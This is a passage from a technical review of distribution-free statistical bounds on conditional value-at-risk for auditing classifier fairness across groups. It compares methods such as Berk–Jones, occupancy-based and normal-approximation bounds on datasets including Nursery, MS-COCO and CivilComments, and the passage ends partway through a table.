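The Berk–Jones statistic, from a 1979 paper by Robert Berk and Douglas Jones, replaces the equal margins with equal probabilities. The $i$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers, $U_{(i)}$, follows a Beta($i$, $n-i+1$) distribution. The auditor sets each $b_i$ so that $U_{(i)}$ falls below it with the same small probability $s$, using the largest $s$ that keeps the chance of this happening at any of the $n$ ranks within δ. Because failures at neighbouring ranks overlap, software finds $s$ by trial and error. The Berk–Jones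 margin is somewhat wider than the KS margin near the median but much narrower at the top.

A hand calculation shows how much this helps. If each of the 500 ranks had a failure probability of 0.0001, the total would be at most 0.05, so $s$ is at least 0.0001. For an all-zero sample, only the limit at the top rank matters, and the share left over is at most $1-0.0001^{1/500}$, or 1.8%. The CVaR bound is therefore at most 0.18.

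| Tail share | KS bound | Berk–Jones bound, at most | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

Whatever the losses are, the KS bound on CVaR is 1 unless ε is smaller than the tail share. At δ = 0.05, getting ε below the tail share takes about 150 people for a tail share of 10%, 600 for 5% and 15,000 for 1%. Halving the tail share quadruples the number. The exact limit for an all-zero sample needs only about twice as many people to stay at the same value when the tail share is halved.

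Berk–Jones still allocates part of the failure probability δ to ranks that the CVaR bound never uses. Snell and colleagues therefore introduced a truncated version, which drops the lower ranks and divides all of δ among the upper ones. With 500 people and β = 0.9, only about the 30 largest losses keep a limit. This is fewer than 50, or 10% of the sample, because the auditor has to be confident that the lowest retained loss is at or above the population's 90th percentile, and the 50th largest loss in the sample could easily be below it.

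The narrower focus makes the truncated version less flexible. It gives no limits below its starting rank, so its quantile bound for the lower 90% of the population is the smallest retained loss. That can make a bound on the average or the median nearly useless. The auditor can still raise β after seeing the losses, but lowering it gives a poor bound.

In the charts by Snell and colleagues, the method labeled "KS" is the band described here, while "DKW" is a different method that uses the same inequality. The DKW method bounds VaR separately at 50 levels, with a failure probability of δ/50 at each. With 500 people, this raises the margin to 0.083, so above the level 0.917 no observed loss is high enough to serve as a bound, and the method uses a bound of 1. Its CVaR bound at β = 0.9 is then at least 0.83, even if every loss in the sample is zero.

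### Many thresholds and several groups

When Snell and colleagues compared 500 thresholds on one sample, they divided δ by 500. If each of $m$ bounds fails with probability at most δ/$m$, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of those probabilities, which is δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, all $m$ bounds hold, including the one for whichever threshold the developer chooses.

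This argument, known as the union bound or Bonferroni correction, holds however the failures are related. It doesn't assume that the candidates are independent, although Snell and colleagues write that it does. They are right that it is too cautious for similar candidates. Neighbouring thresholds give most applicants the same set, so their bounds tend to fail together, and the chance that at least one fails is lower than the sum of their individual chances.

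The developer should also fix the list of thresholds before seeing the sample. Snell and colleagues spaced theirs evenly between the lowest and highest scores in the entire dataset, which included the validation cases. If the scores are probabilities, the developer can space the thresholds evenly from 0 to 1 without using the data.

Several groups need the same correction. If an auditor bounds two groups with δ = 0.05 each, either bound alone has a 95% guarantee, but the guarantee that both hold is only 90%. To make a joint statement at 95%, the auditor uses 0.025 for each. For a group with 500 people, no observed losses and a tail share of 10%, the corrections have these effects:

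| What the auditor bounds | δ for each bound | KS bound | Exact limit at that δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, one group | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| One threshold, two groups | 0.025 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| 500 thresholds, one group | 0.0001 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 500 thresholds, two groups | 0.00005 | 0.995 | 0.20 |

The number of bounds enters only through its logarithm, so going from 500 bounds to 1,000 changes little. Going from one to 500 loosens the bounds substantially and raises the KS bound nearly to its maximum. A developer can avoid most of this loosening by choosing a threshold on one sample and auditing it on another.

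### Limits tuned to the measure

The Berk–Jones limits are the same whether the auditor wants to bound CVaR, the average or the median. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, let a computer search for the limits that give the lowest bound on a chosen measure. The search has to satisfy one constraint, that $n$ sorted uniform numbers all clear their limits with probability at least 1 − δ:

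$$n!\int_{b_n}^{1}\int_{b_{n-1}}^{x_n}\cdots\int_{b_1}^{x_2}dx_1\cdots dx_{n-1}\,dx_n\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

A sample of two people shows the trade-off in the search. If $b_1$ is 0, the constraint at δ = 0.05 allows $b_2$ to be as high as 0.22. Raising $b_1$ to 0.01 lowers that limit to 0.18. Every increase at a low rank reduces the values allowed at high ranks, which matter most for CVaR.

With hundreds of people, the search has hundreds of variables, so Deng and colleagues adjust a small neural network that produces the limits instead of adjusting each limit directly. Existing software computes the integral and its derivatives exactly. The search may end slightly outside the constraint, so they finish by lowering every limit by the same small amount until the constraint holds. This restores the guarantee even if the search went badly, because lower limits are always easier to meet.

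The limits must not depend on the losses the auditor applies them to, because the search could then fit chance variation in that sample. Deng and colleagues recommend using half the sample for the search and the other half for the bound. For a sample of 500 people with no losses, this leaves 250 for the bound and raises the exact limit from 0.06 to 0.12. An auditor who has losses from earlier applicants could use those for the search and keep the whole new sample for the bound.

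Deng and colleagues also give a lower bound on the losses. To show that one group fares worse than another, an auditor needs a lower bound on the first group's CVaR that is above the upper bound on the second's. Deng and colleagues get the lower bound by reversing the order of the losses. The limits that gave the minimum share of the population at or below each loss then give the minimum share at or above it. If $b_1,\dots,b_n$ are valid limits, the share of the population with a loss strictly below $X_{(i)}$ is at most $1-b_{n-i+1}$, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

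For the sample with 25 missed applicants, the KS version of this lower bound is 0, because the 5.5% margin is larger than the 5% of the sample that had a loss. The upper bound is 0.97, so the two bounds barely narrow the range of possible tail losses.

Deng and colleagues prove that each side of their bound holds with probability 1 − δ, which guarantees both together only with probability 1 − 2δ. This contradicts their statement that the construction avoids splitting δ between the two sides. The two-sided DKW inequality, quoted in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), likewise has twice the failure probability of the one-sided form. An auditor who wants both sides to hold together with 95% probability should use δ = 0.025 for each.

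An auditor can also combine bounds for single groups into a bound on CVaR over groups, the measure that Williamson and Menon proposed. This measure never falls when a group's loss rises, so replacing each group's average loss with its upper bound gives an upper bound on the CVaR. In the earlier example with four groups of 250 people, group D had an error rate of 0.3 and the others 0.1. If these rates come from samples, Hoeffding's bound with δ = 0.0125 per group adds 0.094 to each. The CVaR over groups at a tail share of 25% is then at most 0.394, compared with 0.3 in the sample. The deviation between groups subtracts the overall average, so an upper bound on it also requires a lower bound on that average.

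### A normal approximation

A sample's CVaR is a weighted sum of its sorted losses, which statisticians call an L-statistic. In large samples such sums approximately follow a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues use this to limit the toxicity of a language model's answers as rated by people, but their bound applies to any loss with a known range:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\beta+z_{1-\delta}\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big(\max\{X_i,\hat\rho\}\big).$$

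Here $\hat\rho$ is the sample's VaR, and $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. To find $\hat\sigma$, the auditor raises every loss below $\hat\rho$ to $\hat\rho$, takes the variance of the results, and divides that variance by the square of the tail share. This works because, in Rockafellar and Uryasev's identity, a person's loss affects CVaR only through its excess over VaR.

For the sample with 25 missed applicants, VaR is 0 and the losses have a standard deviation of about 0.20. Dividing that deviation by 0.1 and by the square root of 500 gives 0.09, so the bound is 0.46 + 1.645 × 0.09, or 0.61. The KS bound for the same sample is 0.97.

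The improvement comes from a weaker guarantee. Chen and colleagues promise finite-sample control in their introduction, but their theorem guarantees only that the failure probability is at most δ in the limit as the sample grows. If a sample contains no losses, $\hat\sigma$ and the bound are both 0. Suppose 0.5% of people in a population have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, so that the true CVaR is 0.05. About 8% of samples of 500 will contain none of the people with losses, so the bound will fail more often than the 5% the auditor allowed. The theorem excludes this population because it requires losses to vary continuously, which the Nursery losses don't do either.

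An auditor should therefore trust the normal approximation least when the sample's tail looks harmless, which is when its bound is most reassuring.

### Counting where new losses fall

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* aims for a bound nearly as low as the normal approximation's, but with a guarantee for finite samples. The $n$ sorted losses in the auditor's sample divide the range from 0 to 1 into $n+1$ bins. The loss of each of $m$ new people falls into one of these bins, and the method relies on a property of the number of losses in each bin.

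Take two sampled losses and two new ones. There are six ways in which the new losses can be spread over the three bins: both in the same bin (three ways), or one in each of two bins (three ways). All six are equally likely. Sorting the four losses together amounts to choosing which two of the four places belong to the original sample, and there are six equally likely choices. In general, every possible list of counts has probability

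$$\frac{m!\,n!}{(m+n)!}.$$

For each list of counts, the auditor raises every new loss to the top of its bin and computes the CVaR of the new batch. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of these CVaRs across all the lists. When $m$ and $n$ are in the hundreds, there are too many lists to go through, so the auditor draws a large number at random.

When a sample of 500 has no losses, only the top bin matters. In a new batch of 500, the chance that four or more people fall in that bin is about 6%, and the chance of five or more is about 3%. At δ = 0.05, the auditor must therefore allow for four people with a loss of 1. The worst tenth of the batch is 50 people, so the bound on their average loss is 4/50, or 0.08.

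The bound of 0.08 is higher than the exact limit of 0.06 because it applies to one batch of 500, which may by chance have a higher loss than the population it comes from. The 0.06 applies to the whole population. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* states its main theorem for the population, but the proof bounds the loss of the batch. A nursery school that wants to know about this year's applicants may prefer the batch figure. To bound the classifier's loss in general, the auditor needs an infinitely large batch, which an appendix covers, and the bound in this example then falls to 0.06. The formula printed in the appendix uses each bin's lower edge instead of its upper one, which would make the bound 0 for this sample, so an auditor should use the upper edge.

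The proof also has a gap. The lists of counts are equally likely over repeated draws of both the sample and the new batch, but it doesn't follow that they are equally likely once the auditor has seen the sample's losses, as the proof assumes. For example, if the sample happens to contain none of the population's large losses, more new people than usual will land in the top bin. The published proof therefore doesn't establish the paper's finite-sample guarantee for CVaR, though the bound may still hold. The all-zero case above is sound because it involves only one bin.

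*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* searches through many thresholds to choose one, without dividing δ by their number. This is valid if every person's loss stays the same or falls as the sets grow. The tail loss then crosses the permitted limit at a single point, and the search fails only if the bound fails there, so one failure probability covers the whole search. Chen and colleagues use the same reasoning and define their loss so that it always moves in one direction.

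The share of true labels that a set misses, which is the loss in the occupancy experiments, does fall steadily as sets grow. The weighted loss doesn't. Consider again the applicant with scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.18, whose true rank is 4 and whose class weight is 0.8:

| Threshold | Prediction set | Share of true labels missed | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | empty | 1 | 0.8 |
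| 0.40 | {4} | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | {3, 4} | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | {3, 4, 5} | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | all five ranks | 0 | 0.20 |

The weighted loss falls and then rises as the sets grow, because larger sets include more false ranks, so a threshold search that relies on steadily falling losses has no guarantee. A developer can still compute the occupancy bound for one threshold fixed in advance, but must divide δ among the thresholds to compare several, as Snell and colleagues do.

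### The objection from extreme value theory

Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025) write in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* that measures like CVaR fail to "provide any statistical guarantees on extrapolations". They study how much a classifier's score for a favourable outcome changes when they alter only a protected trait, such as race, in someone's record. They fit an extreme value distribution to the largest changes in each group and use it to extrapolate to unseen cases. This is the kind of distribution that the maximum of many independent draws approaches under mild conditions. For a neural network that predicts income, they expected the largest disadvantage over the next 1,000 uses to be 0.14 for white people and 0.42 for Black people.

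The objection is mistaken as a general claim about CVaR. Monjezi and colleagues cite Williamson and Menon's version, which is a measure and a training target without a bound, but others have supplied bounds. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* credits papers from 2007 and 2010 with finite-sample inequalities for bounded losses, and adds one whose margin shrinks when CVaR is small. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* uses the DKW margin to derive an upper bound for any loss with a known maximum. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) also uses the DKW inequality to bound quantiles and CVaR. All of these bounds allow for losses larger than any in the sample, without assuming a shape for the tail.

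The objection is stronger when losses have no maximum, as with the cross-entropy loss in the satellite-image experiment. Suppose one person in a million has a loss of a billion. At a tail share of 10%, these people add 10,000 to the CVaR, but 99.95% of samples of 500 won't include any of them. No rule can give a finite bound valid for every such population, so a bound requires an assumption about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) assumes, for example, that the probability of a large loss falls at least exponentially with its size. The Nursery loss can't exceed 1, so an audit of it needs no such assumption.

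Extreme value theory assumes a form for the tail that is exact only in the limit, and the analyst has to decide where the tail begins. Monjezi and colleagues test whether each tail is suitable and, when a group has too few extreme cases, add synthetic people from a generative model. They acknowledge that they can't check the results against the true tail, because nobody knows it. In 18 of their 80 fits, the distribution had no upper bound, although a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1.

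They also report that in 18 of 40 experiments their measure detected discrimination in the tail that CVaR missed. The correct answer wasn't known, so this doesn't show which measure was right. Some difference is expected, because a few extreme losses barely change CVaR, which averages over the whole tail. Someone mainly concerned with the single worst outcome needs a measure other than CVaR.

A distribution-free method is of little use for that purpose. If losses vary continuously, there is a two-thirds chance that at least one of the next 1,000 applicants will have a larger loss than any of the first 500, by the same counting argument as for the bins. Without assuming something about the shape of the tail, the auditor can't say how much larger that loss will be, except that it will be at most 1.

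## How tight have the bounds proved on real data?

A bound on CVaR is tight if it is close to the actual CVaR. In tests that Snell and colleagues ran on photographs, the tightest bound was about twice the actual CVaR, and the loosest was 1, the highest possible loss.

In all of these tests, the researchers split a labelled dataset at random, compute a bound from one part, measure the actual losses on another, and repeat this with new splits. Snell and colleagues used 1,000 splits, 500 validation cases and δ = 0.05.

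### The Nursery applicants

The Nursery experiment used one threshold, fixed in advance, so that any difference between the results would come from the bounding methods. With 500 applicants per group and a tail share of 10%, the truncated Berk–Jones method gave the lowest bound on CVaR for both groups.

Snell and colleagues show these bounds in a chart without giving the numbers, but the formulas limit how low each bound can go. At this sample size, the KS bound is never below 0.55 and the DKW bound is never below 0.83, while the truncated Berk–Jones bound can fall to 0.13 or lower if the sample has no losses. The KS and DKW bounds were therefore certain to be loose unless the classifier's tail loss was very high.

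The Nursery data also contain every possible combination of the eight features exactly once, 12,960 in all, instead of a sample of real applicants. Rajkovic (1997) writes in *Nursery Database* that the cases "completely cover the attribute space". A combination that no family in Ljubljana ever had therefore counts as much as the most common one. The data can still be used to compare distribution-free bounds, which should work for any population. But a CVaR computed from them describes a population in which every combination is equally common, not the families who applied.

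Biolab's *Nursery dataset* (1997), a page that documents the data, lists the decision rules in full. Applying them to every combination gives the number of cases in each rank and group:

| True rank | Class weight | "Convenient" finances | "Inconvenient" finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not recommended | 0.5 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| 2, recommended | 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, very recommended | 0.7 | 218 | 110 |
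| 4, priority | 0.8 | 2,244 | 2,022 |
| 5, special priority | 0.9 | 1,856 | 2,188 |

Only two cases have rank 2, so its weight of 0.6 has practically no effect. Rank 3 is also rare, with about 17 cases in a typical sample of 500 from the first group and 8 from the second. Rank 1 is common, but a logistic regression can learn to predict it from one feature, because an applicant gets it exactly when the health feature is "not recommended". Most of the errors are therefore probably between the upper ranks, mainly 4 and 5, whose weights are close. This means the experiment hardly tests what happens when class weights differ a lot.

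The two groups also have similar class mixes. Suppose a classifier assigned the wrong rank to a tenth of the applicants of every rank in both groups and made no other errors. The CVaR would be 0.794 for families with convenient finances and 0.799 for the others. A much larger gap on these data would be hard to attribute to the class mix.

### Photographs and the cost of comparing 500 thresholds

Snell and colleagues print figures for MS-COCO, where a model has to list which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph. They used 2,000 photographs, 500 for validation and 1,500 for testing, and the equal-weight loss. Each method chose the threshold with the lowest bound from 500 candidates. At a tail share of 10%, the averages over the trials were:

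| Method | Bound on CVaR | CVaR on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DKW | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| KS | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Order statistics | 0.454 | 0.208 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The order statistics method, like the DKW method, bounds VaR separately at 50 levels. At each level, it uses the Beta distribution to choose one of the sorted losses as the bound.

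The KS bound of 0.971 is high largely because of the correction for 500 thresholds, which cuts δ to 0.0001. This widens the margin from 0.055 to about 0.096, nearly the full 0.1 width of the tail. Of the 50 losses in the sample's worst tenth, the method keeps the two largest and replaces the other 48 with losses of 1. If the two it keeps average 0.3, the bound is (48 + 0.6)/50, or about 0.97. For a threshold fixed in advance, the method would keep 23 real losses. A sample with a CVaR of 0.21 would then have a bound between about 0.64 and 0.76, still at least three times the sample's CVaR.

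The correction also affects which threshold the developer selects. A KS bound computed this way depends on two photographs in 500, and the thresholds it selected had a slightly higher actual CVaR than those selected by the Berk–Jones methods. The DKW method's margin is 0.115, wider than the whole tail, so its bound is 1 for every threshold and gives no basis for choosing one. The actual CVaR of 0.500 is the loss from listing either all 80 kinds of object or none.

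Even the best bound, 0.419, is well above the actual 0.207. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because with 500 photographs and δ = 0.0001 no valid rule can give a bound below 0.18 for a sample with no losses. The tail is also harder to bound than other features of the loss distribution. When the developer chose the threshold using the measure being bounded, the ordinary Berk–Jones bound exceeded the actual average loss by 0.040 (0.088 against 0.048), the actual VaR by 0.045 (0.179 against 0.134) and the actual CVaR by 0.245.

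### Choosing a threshold by the average or by the tail

A developer who selects the threshold with the lowest bound on CVaR gets a better guarantee for the tail and a worse one for the average. Snell and colleagues measured this trade-off with the Berk–Jones bound on MS-COCO, CIFAR-100 and Go Emotions. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs, each belonging to one of 100 classes. Go Emotions contains Reddit comments, each labelled with one or more of 28 emotions.

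| Dataset | Threshold chosen by | Bound on the average | Bound on CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | Average | 0.088 | 0.472 |
| MS-COCO | CVaR | 0.107 | 0.453 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average | 0.156 | 0.664 |
| CIFAR-100 | CVaR | 0.353 | 0.627 |
| Go Emotions | Average | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| Go Emotions | CVaR | 0.241 | 0.570 |

Selecting by CVaR makes little difference on MS-COCO. On Go Emotions, it lowers the tail guarantee by 0.130 and raises the average guarantee by 0.094, which a developer worried about the worst cases might well accept. The trade-off looks poor on CIFAR-100, where the tail guarantee falls by 0.037 and the average guarantee more than doubles.

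On CIFAR-100, the CVaR bound of 0.627 that Snell and colleagues obtained by selecting for CVaR may be no better than the bound for a useless policy that lists all 100 classes for every photograph. That policy has a loss of 0.5 on each photograph. With 500 photographs and δ = 0.0001, the highest Berk–Jones limit leaves between 1.8% and 3.0% of the population unaccounted for, and the bound assigns these cases a loss of 1. At a tail share of 10%, as in the MS-COCO test, the policy's CVaR bound would therefore be between 0.59 and 0.65.

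CLIP classified the photographs without training on these classes, so some of its mistakes were probably severe, and large sets avoid such mistakes. The bound on the average also varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 0.126, which suggests that the selected threshold, and therefore the set size, changed a lot from one sample to the next. An auditor who sees only the CVaR bound can't tell whether a developer lowered it with better predictions or with larger sets, so the auditor also needs the average set size.

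Snell and colleagues recommend selecting a threshold by the measure the guarantee is for. In their table, each measure's bound was lowest when the threshold was selected by that measure.

### How often the bounds failed

At δ = 0.05, a bound may fail in up to 50 of 1,000 trials. In Snell and colleagues' experiment on MS-COCO, where the methods compared 500 thresholds, the CVaR on the test photographs never exceeded its bound for any of the five methods. They also bounded the VaR interval, which is the average of the quantile function between two levels, and those bounds failed at most once in 1,000 trials.

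With a fixed threshold and no correction, the VaR-interval bounds still rarely failed, at most 5 times in 1,000 on Go Emotions and 2 in 1,000 on CIFAR-100. But these bounds come from limits on the whole loss distribution, and those limits failed much more often. The true distribution fell below them somewhere in up to 4.3% of trials, close to the permitted 5%.

The limits have little slack when the threshold is fixed. Slack appears when the auditor turns them into a bound on one measure. If the limits fail slightly at one loss value, the average over a range of quantiles will usually stay below its bound, because the limits are too cautious everywhere else. The limits guarantee every measure at once, so they are looser than necessary for an auditor who uses only one or two. Comparing many thresholds adds more slack, because the correction is too cautious when the thresholds are similar. On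 MS-COCO, the limits failed in at most 0.7% of trials.

Snell and colleagues report no failure rates for the Nursery experiment.

### One hundred comments about Black women

An auditor often has far fewer than 500 cases from the group of greatest concern. Deng and colleagues tested their tuned limits on 100 comments that mention Black women. The comments came from CivilComments, a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for the groups they mention. They bounded the loss of Detoxify, a ready-made model that gives the probability that a comment is toxic, using a tail share of 25% and a δ of 0.01.

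| Method | Bound on CVaR | Bound on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Berk–Jones | 0.912 | 0.25 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.864 | 0.50 |
| Tuned limits | 0.855 | 0.23 |

The loss here is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for not), so these figures can't be compared with those for prediction sets. A Brier score of 0.855 corresponds to giving a harmless comment a 92% probability of being toxic. Under the best bound, a quarter of the comments could be misjudged about that badly.

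Deng and colleagues don't give the actual CVaR for this group, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Their bound on a smoothed median of the group's losses was 0.0002, so at least about half of the comments have almost no loss. A companion experiment found an average loss of about 0.20 over four groups, including this one. If comments mentioning Black women have the same average, nearly all of their loss is in the worst half, so the CVaR for the worst quarter is between 0.4 and 0.8 and the bounds are loose by 0.05 to 0.5.

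Tuning improved the CVaR bound by only 0.009 over the truncated method, but it also keeps a useful bound on the average, which the truncated method gives up. The general method reserves half of the sample for tuning, but in describing this experiment Deng and colleagues mention only the 100 comments and say that the training aimed to "overfit". If they tuned the limits on the same comments they used to compute the bounds, the tuned row has no valid guarantee.

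### The occupancy method and the meaning of tightness

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* measures tightness differently. The developer sets a target CVaR, and the method looks for the smallest prediction sets whose bound meets it, rather than bounding the CVaR of a given threshold. The loss was the share of true labels missed, and the target was a CVaR of at most 0.4 at a tail share of 20%, with a failure probability of 0.1. Each of 1,000 trials used 200 cases to compute the bound and a batch of 500 to test it.

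Besides MS-COCO and Go Emotions, the experiment used 798 gut images in which a model had to mark the pixels showing polyps, growths that can become cancerous. The "risk gap" is the average distance between the target of 0.4 and the batch's actual CVaR. Coverage is the share of trials in which the batch met the target, and it should be at least 0.90.

| Dataset | Risk gap, truncated Berk–Jones | Risk gap, occupancy | Coverage, occupancy | Coverage, normal approximation |
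|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 0.324 | 0.120 | 0.935 | 0.844 |
| MS-COCO | 0.325 | 0.082 | 0.959 | 0.841 |
| Go Emotions | 0.336 | 0.139 | 0.925 | 0.844 |

On MS-COCO, the occupancy method cut the risk gap by about three quarters compared with truncated Berk–Jones, and the average set from 6.8 labels to 3.3. (The paper's headline reduction of 78.64% is for the VaR interval.) Shorter sets are more useful, but a smaller risk gap means a higher actual loss. Truncated Berk–Jones met the target of 0.4 in every batch, with an actual CVaR that averaged 0.075, compared with about 0.32 for the occupancy method. For the worst-served fifth of the photographs, the model therefore missed roughly a third of the objects with the occupancy method, instead of one in thirteen. Both averages are below the target, so whether the occupancy method is an improvement depends on whether the person who chose 0.4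 considered that loss acceptable or only an outer limit.

The search over thresholds may also explain some of the difference. With this loss, neither method has to divide δ among the thresholds, but the paper does not report whether δ was divided for truncated Berk–Jones. With 200 cases, dividing δ = 0.1 by 500 would raise the lowest possible bound for a sample without losses from 0.06 to 0.21 with either method.

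The last column concerns the normal approximation of Chen and colleagues, which missed its target in about 16% of trials instead of 10%. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* concludes that the approximation lacks valid control when the sample is small. But the approximation bounds the CVaR of the population, while the experiment checked the CVaR of a batch of 500, which varies from batch to batch. Even a perfect 90% bound for the population would cover a new batch less often. If both sources of variation are roughly normal, the expected coverage is

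$$\Phi\!\left(1.28\sqrt{\frac{1/200}{1/200+1/500}}\right)\approx0.86,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. So about four of the six missing percentage points come from the choice of test. The other two suggest that the approximation really is somewhat too optimistic with 200 cases, as its lack of a finite-sample guarantee would lead one to expect.

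The occupancy method's coverage was above 0.90 on all three datasets. These results are useful evidence because the method's published proof has a gap, but three datasets can't guarantee coverage for every loss distribution.

### Evidence about groups

The MS-COCO, CIFAR-100, Go Emotions and polyp experiments didn't divide the cases into groups, so they provide no evidence about fairness. The Nursery experiment did, but it didn't test the claim in Snell and colleagues' introduction that their framework can "achieve fairness by equalizing a target risk measure across groups". They fixed the threshold, bounded each group separately and compared the methods. They didn't change the classifier to help the worse-off group or test whether the groups' actual tail losses differed.

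Deng and colleagues came closer to comparing groups. They bounded the largest difference in median loss between any two of four groups of comments, those mentioning Black women, white women, Black men and white men, while choosing among 50 settings of the model's confidence. The actual difference was 0.00004. With 100 comments per group, the bound on it was 0.909 with the DKW inequality, 0.075 with Berk–Jones and 0.016 with the tuned limits.

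This is a much tighter bound on a quantity that matters to fairness, but the difference in medians was easy to bound. The typical comment has almost no loss, so every group's median is close to zero. Nearly all of the loss is in the worst half of the comments, and the median doesn't depend on how large those losses are. The same tuning method limited the difference in medians to 0.016 but could only limit the CVaR for comments mentioning Black women to 0.855. The groups could have very different tails without violating either bound.

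These groups also consist of comments, not people. Anyone can write a comment that mentions Black women, so the person harmed by an error may not be a Black woman.

In two further experiments, one on images of cells and one on film recommendations, Deng and colleagues used bounds on inequality to choose a threshold. In both, the threshold with the lower bound spread the losses more evenly. In the film data, this also held within subgroups defined by age and gender, which the method had not used. They caution that a more equal distribution can still leave some people worse off, so the size of the losses also matters.

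## What happens when there are too many groups to check one by one?

An auditor who records twenty yes-or-no attributes for each person, such as sex, disability and foreign birth, can sort people into 1,048,576 groups, one for each combination. Every extra attribute doubles the number. The finite-sample bounds inside one group were already loose with 500 people, and sampling 500 from every group would take 524 million people, which is infeasible. The correction for computing so many bounds is a smaller problem, and its effect might be tolerable. At a tail share of 10%, dividing δ = 0.05 among all the groups raises the lowest valid CVaR bound from 0.06 to 0.33 for a group of 500 with no observed losses.

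### The cost of finding the largest gap

In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Lucas Monteiro Paes and colleagues ask whether an auditor can avoid sampling every group. They start from a measure that covers many standard definitions of group fairness. Let $m_g$ be the rate of some outcome in group $g$, such as the share of wrong answers, and let $w_g$ be the group's weight. The group's gap is its distance from the weighted average:

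$$\Delta_g=|m_g-\bar m|,\qquad \bar m=\sum_g w_g m_g.$$

The maximum gap is the largest $\Delta_g$. The auditor only has to decide whether all groups have the same rate or some group has a gap of at least ε, and doesn't have to estimate the maximum gap itself.

Even this takes an enormous sample. The proof compares two imaginary populations with groups of equal size. In one, every group has a rate of 0.5. In the other, a single group has a rate of about 0.5 + ε and the rest have a rate of 0.5. Detecting the difference takes on the order of 1/ε² people from that group, and with a million groups only one person in a million belongs to it. Any test that draws people at random therefore needs a sample of order $|\mathcal G|/\varepsilon^2$, where $|\mathcal G|$ is the number of groups. For 1,048,576 groups and ε = 0.1, the inequality in the proof shows that a test needs at least 34 million people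 to be right 99% of the time. Michael Kearns and colleagues had shown in 2018 that a sample of this order is also enough, so no test of the maximum gap could do much better than theirs.

### Testing the worst tenth of the groups

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the maximum with a CVaR. Williamson and Menon had used CVaR over group averages as a training objective, and here it applies to the gaps:

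$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}\;\max_{Q:\;\sum_{g\in Q}w_g\le 1-\beta}\;\sum_{g\in Q}w_g\Delta_g.$$

$Q$ is the set of groups in the tail. With equal weights and a tail share of 10%, it contains the tenth of the groups with the largest gaps. If the tail holds only one group, CVaR equals the maximum gap. Otherwise, CVaR is at most the maximum gap, so a CVaR of at least ε proves that some group has a gap of at least ε, but a group can have a gap that large even when CVaR is below ε.

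This definition allows only whole groups in the tail, whereas ordinary CVaR can split a group at the boundary. A group with a weight of 0.12 can't fit in a tail of 0.10, however large its gap, so the theorems assume that no group weighs more than the tail share.

The test itself never computes this CVaR. It estimates how much the rates vary between groups,

$$V=\sum_g w_g m_g^2-\bar m^2,$$

which is always at least $(1-\beta)$ times the square of the CVaR. The auditor reports a violation if the estimate reaches $(1-\beta)\varepsilon^2/2$.

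Estimating $V$ requires pairs of people from the same group, because $m_g^2$ is the chance that two random members both have the outcome. Suppose the outcome is a wrong answer. If every group has an error rate of 0.5, the classifier is wrong about both people in 25% of pairs. If half the groups have a rate of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, the overall error rate is still 0.5, but the classifier is wrong about both people in 29% of pairs. The auditor can detect that difference with at most two people from any group and none from most groups. To correct for the groups that the sample misses, the auditor divides each group's contribution to the estimate by the chance of drawing enough of its members.

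The sample must be large enough to include pairs of people from the same group. Among 1,024 people there are about 524,000 pairs, and with 1,048,576 equal groups each pair has about a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a group, so the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.5. With 10,000 people it is about 48. The expected number of matches grows with the square of the sample size, so the sample size needs to grow only with the square root of the number of groups.

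For unequal weights, the required sample is of order $2^{H/2}$, where

$$H=3\log_2\sum_g w_g^{2/3}$$

is the Rényi entropy of order 2/3, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. Equal weights give the largest possible value, $\log_2|\mathcal G|$, and so a sample of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal G|}$, or 1,024 in the example. If each of the twenty attributes independently applies to 20% of people and the weights are population shares, the figure falls to about 260. To get this rate, the auditor must sample each group in proportion to $w_g^{2/3}$, so a group with a thousand times the weight of another appears only a hundred times as often.

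An auditor who can choose groups and then find people in them can use an even smaller sample. The auditor includes each group with probability proportional to its weight and samples exactly two people from every included group. Each person can then be paired with another from the same group, and the required sample size no longer depends on the number of groups.

The figure of 1,024 leaves out some large factors. For equal weights, ε = 0.1 and a tail share of 10%, the formulas give these numbers, each still to be multiplied by an unspecified constant:

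| Test | Order of the sample | 2²⁰ groups | 2³⁰ groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum gap, people drawn at random | $\lvert\mathcal G\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | 105 million | 107 billion |
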